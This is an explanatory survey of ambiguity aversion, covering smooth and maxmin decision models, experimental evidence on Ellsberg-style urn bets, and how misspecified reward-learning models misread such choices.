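They made each state a pair consisting of the label drawn and the colour drawn. Each possible mix in the label urn then gives one prior over these pairs. For convenience they used a label urn with six balls, two of them marked r, so the number marked b can be anything from 0 to 4, which gives five priors. Scenario II rules out 0 and 4. In scenario III, the person learns the exact mix, here two balls of each kind. The table gives the values of $100 bets with the square-root φ and equal weight on every mix still possible.

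| Bet on | Chance of winning if 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 balls are marked b | Scenario I | Scenario II | Scenario III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 1/3 in every case | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Blue | 5/9, 4/9, 1/3, 2/9, 1/9 | $31.23 | $32.70 | $33.33 |
| Label b | 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 | $25.18 | $31.84 | $33.33 |

This gives all the choices Epstein wanted. The bettor avoids ambiguity in both urns, and more strongly in the label urn. The bet on blue gains value in scenario II. In scenario III no ambiguity remains, and she treats the compound lottery correctly. Only μ differs between the scenarios. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the same ordering holds for any strictly concave φ, as long as μ is symmetric in b and g.

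Epstein had partly anticipated this answer. He objected that if one may always add states, nobody could refute the assumption that people follow expected utility when they bet on priors, especially when the label urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues responded that one can test the assumption when both urns are real, and that the choice of states is not arbitrary, because the states must be detailed enough to express all the person's information.

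The reply shows that a fixed φ can fit Epstein's examples, but the values it gives depend heavily on how the states are described. The square-root φ values the bet on blue at $21.59 with Epstein's three priors and at $31.23 with the five. An observer who saw someone pay $31.23 and used Epstein's states would conclude that she was much less averse to ambiguity than she is. To apply a φ inferred in one situation to another, the observer needs to know which possibilities the person distinguishes in each.

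### Priors that data could identify

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a different foundation, without a separate assumption about bets on priors. They treat the priors as a statistical model that data could identify, so a full description of the state would reveal which prior is right. For example, if someone tosses a coin forever, the long-run frequency of heads reveals its bias. For an urn, the state can include both the colour drawn and the mix of balls, which one could check afterwards by emptying the urn. Formally, some function k must assign a prior to every state, such that each prior P gives probability 1 to the set of states s where k(s) = P.

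Their derivation starts from the sure-thing principle, which ambiguity-averse people violate for some events but not for all.

1. Collect the events for which the person's choices obey the principle, both for the event and for its complement. In the urn, "the mix is 20 red and 80 black" would be such an event, but "the ball is red" would not. Denti and Pomatto interpret these events as the hypotheses she has in mind.
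2. Their main axiom concerns a person who prefers f to g given each of these hypotheses. It requires that mixing both acts with the same third act never reverses her preference. Hedging can therefore help her only against doubt about which hypothesis is true.
3. Together with five more standard axioms, this one holds if and only if the smooth formula represents her choices with an identifiable set of priors.

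The choices also determine U and φ up to the choice of a zero and a unit, and they determine μ unless φ is linear. This partly answers Epstein, since the person's choices now determine what is ambiguous to her. The result also does not require her to mishandle compound lotteries. But an observer must still see how she ranks acts that depend on the hypotheses themselves, such as bets on the mix in the urn. The theorem also requires a μ that gives no single prior a positive weight, so it does not cover the example with priors of 0.2 and 0.8. In *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, Ozbek (2026) has since developed a version for finitely many states.

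### Where the predictions differ from maxmin's

In the smooth model, unlike the maxmin model, adding the same utility to every outcome can change the ambiguity premium. The bettor with the square-root φ has a premium of $5 on the $100 bet if she has nothing else, but only $2.30 if she also has $50 for certain. Ozbek cites an experiment in which Baillon and Placido (2019) rejected constant ambiguity aversion and mostly found that aversion decreased as people became better off. This could be because people mind ambiguity less or because they perceive less of it, and Ozbek's version allows for both.

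Kinks should affect how people invest. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in one of three states. One state had a known chance of ⅓, and the chances of the other two were unknown. Kinked preferences imply that people will hold equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets over a range of prices, whereas smooth preferences imply that they will almost never do so. A kinked alpha-maxmin model explained the choices of 43% of the subjects better than a model with a single uniform prior, and the single-prior model did better for 45%. The smooth model is harder to test with such data because its predictions depend on the scale of U, so this result does not show whether the kinked or the smooth model fits better.

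Epstein's other thought experiment is a more direct comparison. Two urns contain red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and people on opposite sides of the planet filled them independently. Suppose the chance of red in each urn is 0.2 or 0.8, all four combinations are equally likely, and the prize is $100.

| Bet | Possible expected utilities | Smooth model, square-root φ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
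| Red from urn 1 | 20, 20, 80, 80 | $45 | $20 |
| Coin toss between red from urn 1 and red from urn 2 | 20, 50, 50, 80 | $47.47 | $20 |
| Coin toss between blue from urn 1 and red from urn 2 | 20, 50, 50, 80 | $47.47 | $20 |
| Coin toss between red and blue from urn 1 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | $50 | $50 |

Under both models, the last bet is the best because it is a perfect hedge. Epstein thought an ambiguity-averse person should also be indifferent between the first two bets, since unrelated urns do not hedge each other. He proved that the smooth model cannot combine these preferences. If φ is strictly concave and the coin toss between the two reds has no extra value, every prior with positive weight must make red equally likely in both urns. Blue from urn 1 would then also hedge red from urn 2 perfectly, so the last two bets would be equally good.

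Klibanoff and colleagues accepted the proof but not the intuition. The coin toss halves the person's exposure to each urn, just as holding two independent shares instead of one reduces an investor's risk. They compared the maxmin bettor to an investor who is so risk-averse that only the worst outcome matters to them, and who therefore sees no benefit in diversifying.

Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, tested this disagreement in an experiment with 97 students. The experiment used decks of five black and five red cards. Either one or four of the black cards were spades, and either one or four of the red cards were hearts. The experimenters set these numbers by drawing balls marked 1 or 4 from a bag whose mix the students did not know. Students stated certainty equivalents for a €20 bet on a spade, a €20 bet on a heart, and a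 mixed bet that combined the two using a die roll.

In the two-ball condition, separate draws determined the numbers of spades and hearts, so the mixed bet diversified across two independent ambiguities, whereas in the one-ball condition a single draw determined both numbers, so the mixed bet offered no diversification. The smooth model predicts that ambiguity-averse people will value the mixed bet more than its parts only in the two-ball condition. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin predict indifference in both conditions.

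A separate pair of bets identified 31 students as ambiguity-averse, 50 as neutral and 16 as ambiguity-seeking. On average, the ambiguity-averse students valued the mixed bet at €1.06 more than its parts in the two-ball condition, but only €0.12 more in the one-ball condition. In the two-ball condition, 21 of the 31 preferred the mixed bet, three were indifferent and seven preferred the parts.

These results favour the smooth model over maxmin, but the smooth model's predictions were less accurate for the other groups. It predicts that ambiguity-seeking students would dislike the mixed bet in the two-ball condition, yet on average they valued it at €0.30 more than its parts. Both models predict that neutral students would be indifferent, but only 26 of the 50 were. Some variational preferences can also explain the ambiguity-averse students' choices because, as Klibanoff and colleagues point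 out, they too make this kind of diversification valuable. The evidence is therefore mainly against models that use only the lowest and highest expected utilities.

In a follow-up with 86 other students, Cubitt and colleagues openly filled the bag with equal numbers of the two kinds of ball, which turned every bet into a compound lottery with known odds. Twenty students still made the choice that had counted as ambiguity-averse, and 16 made the opposite one. Some of the original 31 may have disliked compound lotteries rather than unknown odds, a possibility that other experiments have examined directly. But the 20 students in the follow-up did not value the mixed bet significantly more in the two-ball condition than in the one-ball condition, so a dislike of compound lotteries does not easily explain the main result. The comparison is only suggestive, because the follow-up came later and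 the researchers did not assign students to the two experiments at random.

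## How common and how strong is ambiguity aversion?

Estimates of the share of people who are ambiguity-averse range from about a tenth to about a half. Much of the spread comes from how experimenters ask the question, how they pay for the answers and whom they count as neutral. Some people like unknown odds, and many who avoid them in a fifty-fifty bet seek them out when winning is unlikely.

### Prices for four urns

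The ambiguity premium is easiest to see when people put a price on each bet. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) asked 142 people for the lowest price at which they would sell bets on four urns. Each urn held ten balls, red or black, and a bet paid out if the person had named the colour of the ball drawn. The first 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another 38 could win 20 Canadian dollars per urn in a second round.

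| Urn | Number of red balls | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven-ticket | Any number from 0 to 10, equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 or 10, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

After people had named their prices, a random offer came up for each bet. A person whose price was below the offer received the offer, and otherwise she kept the bet and played it. Asking too much could cost her a good offer and asking too little could force her to sell cheaply, so the best policy is normally to state her certainty equivalent. (This can fail for people who depart from expected utility even when they know the odds.)

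On average, people priced the unknown urn 18 cents below the known urn in the $2 round and about $1.70 below it in the $20 round. These premiums are 17% and 20% of the known urn's price, so raising the prize tenfold did not reduce the aversion. But the premium varied a great deal between people, with a standard deviation of 33 cents in the $2 round. One person priced the unknown urn $1.20 above the known one.

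The other two urns are compound lotteries. Multiplying out the probabilities gives each colour a chance of ½, as in the known urn, yet in the $2 round people priced the eleven-ticket urn 13 cents lower than the known urn and the all-or-nothing urn 11 cents lower. So well over half of the average discount on the unknown urn also appears when people know all the odds but have to combine two stages.

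The link is even stronger within individuals. Halevy counted people as ambiguity-neutral if they set the same price for the known and unknown urns. Of the 28 neutral people, 22 also set that price for both compound lotteries, where chance alone would have produced four or five. Of the 114 who were not neutral, only one priced the compound lotteries the same as the known urn. Seventeen of the 22 asked for half the prize every time, perhaps because it was a convenient round number, but the link remains when they are excluded.

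These results are awkward for Gilboa and Schmeidler's original version of the maxmin model. It assumes that people reduce lotteries with known odds, so an ambiguity-averse person should mark down the unknown urn and nothing else. One person in 142 did that. (The version by Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues, which uses sums of money instead of lotteries, makes no prediction about compound lotteries.)

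Twenty-five people fitted subjective expected utility, and Halevy sorted the remaining 116 into two groups of 58. One group priced the known and all-or-nothing urns about equally but mostly disliked the eleven-ticket urn. This fits a theory that the economist Uzi Segal proposed in 1987, in which people see the unknown urn as a compound lottery and underweight the chance of winning at each stage. Only the eleven-ticket urn leaves something to chance at both stages, so the underweighting lowers its value twice.

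People in the other group tended to like an urn less the more its outcome depended on the first stage. The smooth formula gives this ranking if a person applies φ to the possible mixes even when their odds are known, which the theory does not require. With linear utility and a square-root φ, $2 bets on the known, eleven-ticket and all-or-nothing urns would be worth $1, 83 cents and 50 cents. The even split is less clear-cut than it sounds, because 47 people's prices fit neither theory exactly and Halevy assigned them to the one that seemed closer.

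### Do the same people dislike compound lotteries?

Halevy concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion should also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found a much weaker link between ambiguity aversion and this failure. They gave 115 students five bets with a €50 prize: one on a known urn, one on an unknown urn and three on compound lotteries. For each bet, the students chose between playing it and taking a sure amount, for every whole number of euros from 0 to 50.

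One of the students filled the unknown urn by blindly drawing two balls from a bag of 12 whose mix of colours the students didn't know. The experimenters did not see the two balls either, and each student picked her own winning colour, so the students had little reason to suspect a trick.

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral people | 28 | 30 |
| Of these, reduced compound lotteries | 22 | 13 |
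| People who were not neutral | 114 | 85 |
| Of these, reduced compound lotteries | 1 | 4 |

More than half of the ambiguity-neutral students valued at least one compound lottery differently from the known urn. Four students reduced compound lotteries without being ambiguity-neutral. All four were ambiguity-averse and were among the 75 advanced engineering students in the sample. Better mathematical training evidently did not make people indifferent to unknown odds, since 20% of the engineers were ambiguity-neutral, compared with 37.5% of the other students. About 15% of each group reduced compound lotteries.

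Both experiments use a strict test, since even a one-step difference between someone's valuations counts as a failure to reduce. In *Ellsberg re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti call Halevy's criterion demanding and use an easier test. They asked 189 students in Milan and 91 people at the 2015 United Nations climate conference, many of them negotiators, to compare two urns at a time and either choose one or say they were indifferent. In the compound lottery, a coin toss decided whether an urn held only red balls or only black ones. Another urn's mix was unknown, but one "expert" said the balls were all red and a second said they were all black.

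Most people treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, but did not treat the urn with the disagreeing experts that way. Most were also not ambiguity-neutral, and their attitude to ambiguity was much more closely associated with their attitude to the experts' urn than with their attitude to the coin-toss urn. Difficulty with compound lotteries may explain part of what Halevy observed, but many people who can handle a simple compound lottery still dislike unknown odds.

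### Fifty portfolio choices

The prices someone gives for a few urns reveal little about that person, because a mistake can look like a preference. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, therefore collected 50 choices from each of 154 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each choice involved one account with known odds and two ambiguous ones, and prices changed at random from round to round. This is the experiment that Dembo and colleagues later reanalysed.

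Someone who holds equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts avoids all ambiguity, because their payoff no longer depends on how the remaining ⅔ chance divides between those accounts. Risk aversion also encourages equal holdings, but for every pair of accounts. A person who balances the two ambiguous accounts more closely than the other pairs is therefore probably ambiguity-averse. Some people did this round after round.

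Ahn and colleagues fitted a model to each person with separate parameters for risk aversion, ambiguity attitude and pessimism (overweighting the chances of low payoffs). They could not reject subjective expected utility for 64.3% of people. Only 10.4% were significantly ambiguity-averse and 2.6% ambiguity-seeking, while about a quarter were significantly pessimistic or optimistic.

These figures differ from Halevy's, in which only 20% of people were neutral, because the two tests start from opposite assumptions. Halevy's counts any difference between two prices as a departure from neutrality, so the remaining 80% includes people who were careless with the scale. The other test treats people as expected-utility maximisers unless their choices depart from expected utility at the 5% significance level, so it misses mild aversion. Neither 80% nor 13% is a good estimate of how many people care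 whether odds are known.

Dembo and colleagues also warn that fitting a formula to each person's choices can let plain inconsistency into the estimate of ambiguity aversion. In their reanalysis, they instead use a consistency score between 0 and 1 to measure how far a person's choices are from fitting a model at all.

Suppose someone buys portfolio A when portfolio B would have cost only 95% of her budget. Later, at other prices, she buys B when A would have cost only 90%. Each choice implies that she prefers the portfolio she bought, so no consistent ranking fits both. To score her consistency, we shrink both budgets by the same percentage and compare each purchase only with what the smaller budget could buy. Just below 95% of the original budgets, the first budget could no longer buy B, so the contradiction disappears and her score is 0.95. Roughly, her inconsistent choices wasted up to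 5% of her money.

The same method can score a person under stricter requirements such as expected utility. One shrinks the budgets until some expected-utility maximiser could have made all 50 choices. A stricter model can't give a higher score. Because the experiment treated the two ambiguous accounts alike, the single-prior models here give each account a probability of ⅓.

| Model | Share of people scoring above 0.9 |
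|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| Kinked alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any model with a single prior | 44.8% |
| Kinked or single-prior, whichever fits the person better | 50.0% |
| Any multiple-prior model | 68.2% |

The last row is an upper limit for any multiple-prior model, kinked or smooth, that respects the known chances and treats the two ambiguous accounts alike, because it covers every ranking that does so.

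Using the better of the two rival models raised people's scores by 0.038 on average, so it explained nearly 4% of their budgets that would count as waste under expected utility. The gain was above 0.025 for 53% of people and above 0.05 for 29%. Not all of it is due to ambiguity, because one of the rivals drops the expected-utility formula but keeps a single prior. That model can fit people who distort known odds, but not people who make Ellsberg's choices. Each rival was the better fit for almost the same number of people, and the two fitted 19 people equally well.

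A model that allows multiple priors always fits at least as well as one that allows only a single prior, so Dembo and colleagues checked whether the extra flexibility was merely fitting people's mistakes. They simulated people who chose at random but had the same single-prior scores as the real ones. Allowing multiple priors raised the real people's scores more than the simulated people's, which suggests that many of the departures from expected utility had a pattern that random error would not produce. Yet overall, the real people's choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those of 168 people in an otherwise identical experiment who knew all the odds.

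The typical aversion was also mild. In the kinked model, α = ½ means neutrality when the set contains every possible prior. Most people's best-fitting α was just above ½, and nearly everyone's was below 0.65. With linear utility, a person with α = 0.55 would value a $100 bet on black in Ellsberg's three-colour urn at $30, compared with $33.33 for a neutral person. At α = 0.65, the bet is worth $23.33. The maxmin bettor with priors from 0.35 to 0.65 would pay the same amount for it, so her 30% discount on a fifty-fifty bet would put her among the most averse people in this sample.

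### Paying for one choice at random

Experimenters often pay for only one choice, selected at random at the end, so that they can ask many questions on a limited budget. Ahn and colleagues did this, and so did Abdellaoui and colleagues, whereas Halevy paid for every bet. Paying for one random choice does not distort people's choices if they consider each one separately or maximise expected utility. But an ambiguity-averse person who considers all the choices together can use the random selection as a hedge against ambiguity.

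Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested for ambiguity aversion in 434 people. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and another held two chips of unknown colours. A correct bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid ambiguity.

In the control group, people picked a colour and then made one choice between the bags. In the other groups, they chose one bag for a bet on red and one for a bet on blue, and a die decided which bet would count. People in these groups could hedge perfectly by choosing the unknown bag both times. Because the two bets were equally likely to count, their chance of winning €10.20 was exactly ½ whatever the bag held, which made this better than choosing the known bag twice.

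Half of the control group chose the known bag. With random payment, only 25% to 29% chose it for both colours. It made no significant difference whether the experimenters rolled the die before or after drawing the chips, or whether people faced two choices or six. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of ambiguity-averse people combine the choices into one problem and use the die as a hedge, and that the rest treat each choice separately.

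Random answers would also produce 50% in the first case and 25% in the second. But people who answer at random would pick all four combinations of bags equally often. When the die came last, only 6 of 87 people chose the unknown bag for red and the known bag for blue, so at most about 24 of the 87 could have been choosing at random. If the control group contained the same proportion of random choosers, they would account for only about 7 percentage points of a 25-point drop.

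A follow-up with 215 people found a smaller and less certain effect. Strict ambiguity aversion was 11 percentage points lower with random payment (p = 0.09), which would mean that about a quarter of averse people were hedging. The pandemic cut data collection short. The experimenters had also changed the procedure to fill the unknown bag after the random selection, and in some theories a random draw is a hedge only if the bag's contents are already fixed.

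In principle, even someone with a single choice could hedge by mentally tossing a coin to pick a colour. Baillon and colleagues tested for this too, by filling the bag only after people had chosen. Under the same theories, this should have made the mental coin toss useless and led people to show more aversion, but they did not show more.

Random payment distorts other results more when people can see an opportunity to hedge. In the experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, each student had one winning colour throughout, so they couldn't combine bets on opposite colours. Ahn and colleagues argue that hedging was also difficult in their experiment, because people didn't know what budgets they would face next. The problem is worst in the standard Ellsberg experiment, where people see bets on both colours side by side and a random draw selects one. Such studies have probably understated how common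 ambiguity aversion is.

### Unlikely events, losses and comparisons

Most of these experiments use events with a chance of about ⅓ or ½. When members of a large American survey panel considered urns with balls of ten colours, 58% avoided the urn with the unknown mix if nine of the colours would win, but 60% preferred it if only one would. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's 2015 review describes similar results from earlier experiments, mostly with students.

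Attitudes to ambiguity also reverse between gains and losses. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used movements in stock indices instead of urns. People were ambiguity-averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, and ambiguity-seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses.

The most prominent explanation, according to Abdellaoui and colleagues, is that people respond less to changes in likelihood when they are less sure of the odds. They treat a long shot as less of a long shot and a near certainty as less certain. The alpha-maxmin model can express this. Let p be an event's probability under a person's central prior, and suppose her full set of priors gives it probabilities from 0.7p to 0.7p + 0.3. If α = ⅔, her matching probability for winning on the event is

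⅔ × 0.7p + ⅓ × (0.7p + 0.3) = 0.7p + 0.1

For a loss, the worst prior is the one that makes the event most likely, so the two weights swap and the result is 0.7p + 0.2. With linear utility, she values $100 bets as follows.

| Central probability | Win, known odds | Win, unknown odds | Lose, known odds | Lose, unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 | $17 | −$10 | −$27 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $45 | −$50 | −$55 |
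| 0.9 | $90 | $73 | −$90 | −$83 |

Baillon and Bleichrodt found this pattern. With the same priors, a maxmin bettor's matching probability for a gain would be 0.7p, which is below p however unlikely the event is. The smooth model with a concave φ also implies aversion at every likelihood, as long as the person's beliefs average out to p. Someone who fits either model to fifty-fifty bets and then applies it to bets that are unlikely to win will expect aversion where many people seek ambiguity. Uncertainty about success rates might lead a patient like the one in the table to turn down a treatment that probably works, but draw the same patient to an experimental one that probably doesn't.

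Aversion to compound lotteries also grows with the chance of winning, even though people know the odds. In a separate study, Abdellaoui and colleagues had 94 students value €50 bets, and compared each compound lottery with a simple bet that had the same overall chance of winning. On average, students valued the compound lottery €0.36 less than the simple bet when the chance of winning was 1/12, €1.20 less when it was 1/2 and €2.23 less when it was 11/12.

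Ambiguity aversion also depends on having something to compare with. Halevy cites experiments by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995), in which people valued bets with known and unknown odds about equally when they were not comparing the two. This suggests that someone who considers an ambiguous prospect by itself may not value it any less for being ambiguous. Another explanation, Halevy suggests, is that people find it hard to price any single bet, so their answers are partly arbitrary until they have a second bet to compare it with. His own experiment presented four urns together, which probably encouraged people to distinguish between them.

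In cross-country comparisons, people in most countries are ambiguity averse on average, but the strength of their aversion differs considerably between countries. As within countries, it also depends on how likely the event is and whether people stand to gain or lose, so ranking countries only by fifty-fifty bets for gains could be misleading.

### Stability within a person

Calling someone ambiguity-averse means little unless their attitude to ambiguity is stable from week to week. Within a single session, attitudes seem fairly steady. Dembo and colleagues repeatedly drew random halves of each person's 50 choices and compared the improvement that multiple priors could offer over expected utility with the inconsistency that would remain. Which of the two was larger was statistically clear for 140 of the 154 people. Multiple priors accounted for most of the departure from expected utility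 in about half of the sample, and inconsistency accounted for most of it in the other half.

Evidence over longer periods comes from a broad population sample that answered questions about ambiguity in six waves. Economists used the answers to estimate each person's ambiguity aversion, insensitivity to likelihood and size of errors. All three varied widely between people but were stable over time and between questions about financial markets and those about climate change. People fell into four types, which the economists describe as nearly neutral, averse, seeking and erratic. A person's type helped predict how much she invested in risky assets, even after the economists accounted for other characteristics.

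This stability was found in estimates that draw on many answers and allow for mistakes. A single choice between two urns is much less reliable, particularly for people of the erratic type. Most people also know that experts disagree about financial markets and climate change, so the result may not hold for matters a person knows well from her own work or daily life.

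## How far wrong does an expected-utility learner go?

A learner that assumes expected utility can explain an ambiguity-averse choice only by inferring that the person dislikes risk more than she does, that she expects to lose, or that she chooses partly at random. Its explanation depends on what it holds fixed and which choices it observes, and each explanation leads to different mistakes later. All three can arise with the bettor who has linear utility and priors from 0.35 to 0.65, and who values a $100 bet on either colour in the unknown urn at $35.

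### Mistaking ambiguity aversion for risk aversion

Suppose the learner takes red and black to be equally likely and assumes that utility is a power function, U(x) = x^a. It observes that the bettor finds a sure $35 exactly as good as a $100 bet on the unknown urn, and solves for a:

35^a = ½ × 100^a, so a = ln 0.5 / ln 0.35 ≈ 0.66

Her real exponent is 1, but the estimate still fits the observation perfectly. The error appears only when the learner uses the same exponent for bets with known odds, where it values a chance p of winning $100 at $100 × p^(1/a).

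| Known chance of $100 | Learner's estimate | Value to the bettor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.06 | $10 |
| 50% | $35 | $50 |
| 90% | $85.25 | $90 |

If the learner had to choose for her between the 10% chance and a sure $5, it would take the $5, although the chance is worth twice as much to her.

Milder aversion causes a smaller error. If someone with linear utility values the unknown-urn bet at $45, the learner estimates an exponent of 0.87 and values the known 10% chance at $7.05. For a premium of 17%, the average in Halevy's $2 round, the estimates are 0.79 and $5.39.

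The error can also go the other way, because many people seek ambiguity when they are unlikely to win. Take the alpha-maxmin bettor from the discussion of unlikely events, whose matching probability for winning on an event with central probability p is 0.7p + 0.1. She too has linear utility, so a known fifty-fifty chance of $100 is worth $50 to her. Suppose a learner sees her bet on only one kind of event, treats p as its probability and fits an exponent. It then uses that exponent to estimate what the fifty-fifty chance is worth to her.

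| Events the learner sees | Her value for a $100 bet on them | Fitted exponent | Estimate for the known fifty-fifty bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | $17 | 1.30 | $59 |
| p = 0.5 | $45 | 0.87 | $45 |
| p = 0.9 | $73 | 0.33 | $13 |

She is neutral towards risk, but the learner would conclude from the long shots that she enjoys it and from the near certainties that she is extremely averse to it.

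### Mistaking it for a belief

The learner could instead assume linear utility and estimate the probability of red. If its data include only the maxmin bettor's valuations of bets on red, it estimates P(red) = 0.35. This estimate again fits the data perfectly, and also gives the right value for any other ticket that pays at least as much on red as on black.

But the learner's probabilities must add up to 1, so it gives black a probability of 0.65. It values a $100 bet on black at $65, while the bettor values it at $35. If it had to choose between that bet and a sure $60 for her, it would take the bet and leave her $25 worse off by her own valuation. It would also prefer the bet on black to the matching bet on the known urn, which reverses the preference Ellsberg described. In general, if a ticket pays b dollars on black and a smaller amount r on red, the learner overvalues it by 0.3 × (b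 − r).

More bets on red only make the learner more confident that P(red) is 0.35. Bets on black reveal a problem, since no single probability with linear utility can give $35 for both colours. But if the learner can also adjust utility, it can set P(red) to ½ and the exponent to 0.66. Both bets then fit perfectly, but the learner is now wrong about her attitude to risk instead of her beliefs. Adding a bet on the known urn, which she values at $50, makes a perfect fit impossible. A learner that minimises squared errors would then value all three bets at $40, which is too high for the bets on the unknown urn and too low for the bet on the known one.

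### Mistaking it for noise

Suppose the bettor repeatedly chooses between a known-urn bet that pays $80 and an unknown-urn bet that pays $100. She values them at $40 and $35, so she takes the known urn every time. A Boltzmann learner with even odds and linear utility calculates expected rewards of $40 and $50, so under its model the probability of her choice is

P(known urn) = 1 / (1 + exp(10β)).

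This probability is ½ at β = 0 and falls as β rises, so the learner fits her choices best by setting β to zero and treating them as coin flips. Even then, it gives 20 such choices in a row a probability of about one in a million.

The error also affects choices that involve no ambiguity, because the learner uses one β for every choice. Suppose a share q of the data consists of the urn choices, and the rest are choices between a sure $50 and a sure $40, in which she always takes the $50. The likelihood is then highest when 1/(1 + exp(−10β)) = 1 − q.

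| Share of urn choices | Fitted β | Predicted chance that she takes $50 over $40 | Predicted chance that she takes $2 over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 90% | 55% |
| 25% | 0.11 | 75% | 53% |
| 50% or more | 0 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, reward drops out of the formula, so every reward function fits the data equally well. Her sensible choices between sure amounts therefore no longer help the learner work out what she wants.

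If β is fixed at a positive value and utility is free to vary, a sufficiently flexible learner would conclude that the chooser prefers $80 to $100. With even odds, the $80 bet is better than the $100 bet only if U(80) > U(100).

### Which wrong models still give the right reward?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mismatches a learner can tolerate. Their learner has unlimited data and uses a model f of how a person's reward function leads to her policy, the probability of each action in each situation. Her real policy comes from another model, g. If her true reward function is R, the learner settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The looser test of success is whether R and R′ have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one is whether they rank all policies in the same order.

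A learner that assumes people choose optimally fails even the looser test if the person's choices depart from that assumption at all. A Boltzmann learner passes the looser test if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. It passes the stricter test only if the person also follows the Boltzmann model, though her β may differ from the learner's.

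Ambiguity aversion violates even the looser condition. "Best" here means highest expected reward, so at even odds the best bet is the one with the larger prize. The bettor, however, prefers the known urn whenever its prize is more than 70% as large as the unknown urn's. When it is between 70% and 100% as large, she usually takes the worse bet. If the prizes are equal, as in Ellsberg's example, both bets are best and the theorem requires her to choose them equally often, which she does not. The guarantee would still hold if the learner knew in advance that the ratio of the prizes always lay outside this range.

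The theorem thus treats her aversion as a failure to pursue her reward, which is fair only if the aversion is a mistake. It also assumes the learner knows the odds of each action's consequences, but nobody in Ellsberg's example knows these odds for the unknown urn.

One could instead describe the bettor as having mistaken odds. In inverse reinforcement learning, every action has its own odds, and the framework doesn't link the odds of winning on red with those of winning on black. So as long as winning is better than losing, she behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who thinks each bet on the unknown urn wins 35% of the time. Describing her this way doesn't protect the learner any better, because Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly all models fail both tests if the learner's odds differ from the person's.

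Failing a test doesn't always mean the error is large, so Skalse and Abate (2024) measured its size in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They found that even a tiny error in the assumed probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large.

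To see how a tiny error can matter so much, suppose a learner believes that a bet wins exactly half the time. Adding a million to the reward for winning and subtracting a million from the reward for losing leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the learner cannot tell from any choice about this bet which rewards are right. But if the bet really wins 51% of the time, the change raises the expected reward by 20,000.

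Such rewards are unrealistic for a $100 bet, and a learner that knows roughly how people value money would rule them out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. For money bets, the worked examples are a better guide to the size of the error than this theorem.

A wrong β, by contrast, is harmless in their analysis, because it rescales the estimated rewards without changing their order. But this holds only if the person follows the Boltzmann model with some positive β. No positive β makes the bettor more likely to choose $80 than $100, so the result does not apply when her choices drive the estimate to zero.

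### Can a small error in the model ruin the estimate?

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In a later paper, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including Boltzmann's, guarantees this. Even an arbitrarily small departure from the model can put the learned reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true one.

The trouble arises when people are almost indifferent. At β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser takes an option 50.5% of the time if it is better by 0.02 and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.02, so misjudging her behaviour by one percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking. The bettor's case differs because her choices are regular and the model is badly wrong about them.

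In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging one concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, they construct a hypothetical person who was most likely to take exactly those actions and whose behaviour is as close to the learner's model as one likes in every situation. The learner's estimate of this person's reward still has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction makes the person unusually likely to choose actions very close to the observed ones, and they consider it unlikely to occur in practice. The construction does not apply to choices between two bets, because there are only two actions.

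The encouraging theorem limits the expected error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The theorem requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be a strongly concave function of the unknown reward parameter, both for the person and in the model. The constant c measures how strong the curvature is. Roughly, if raising the parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

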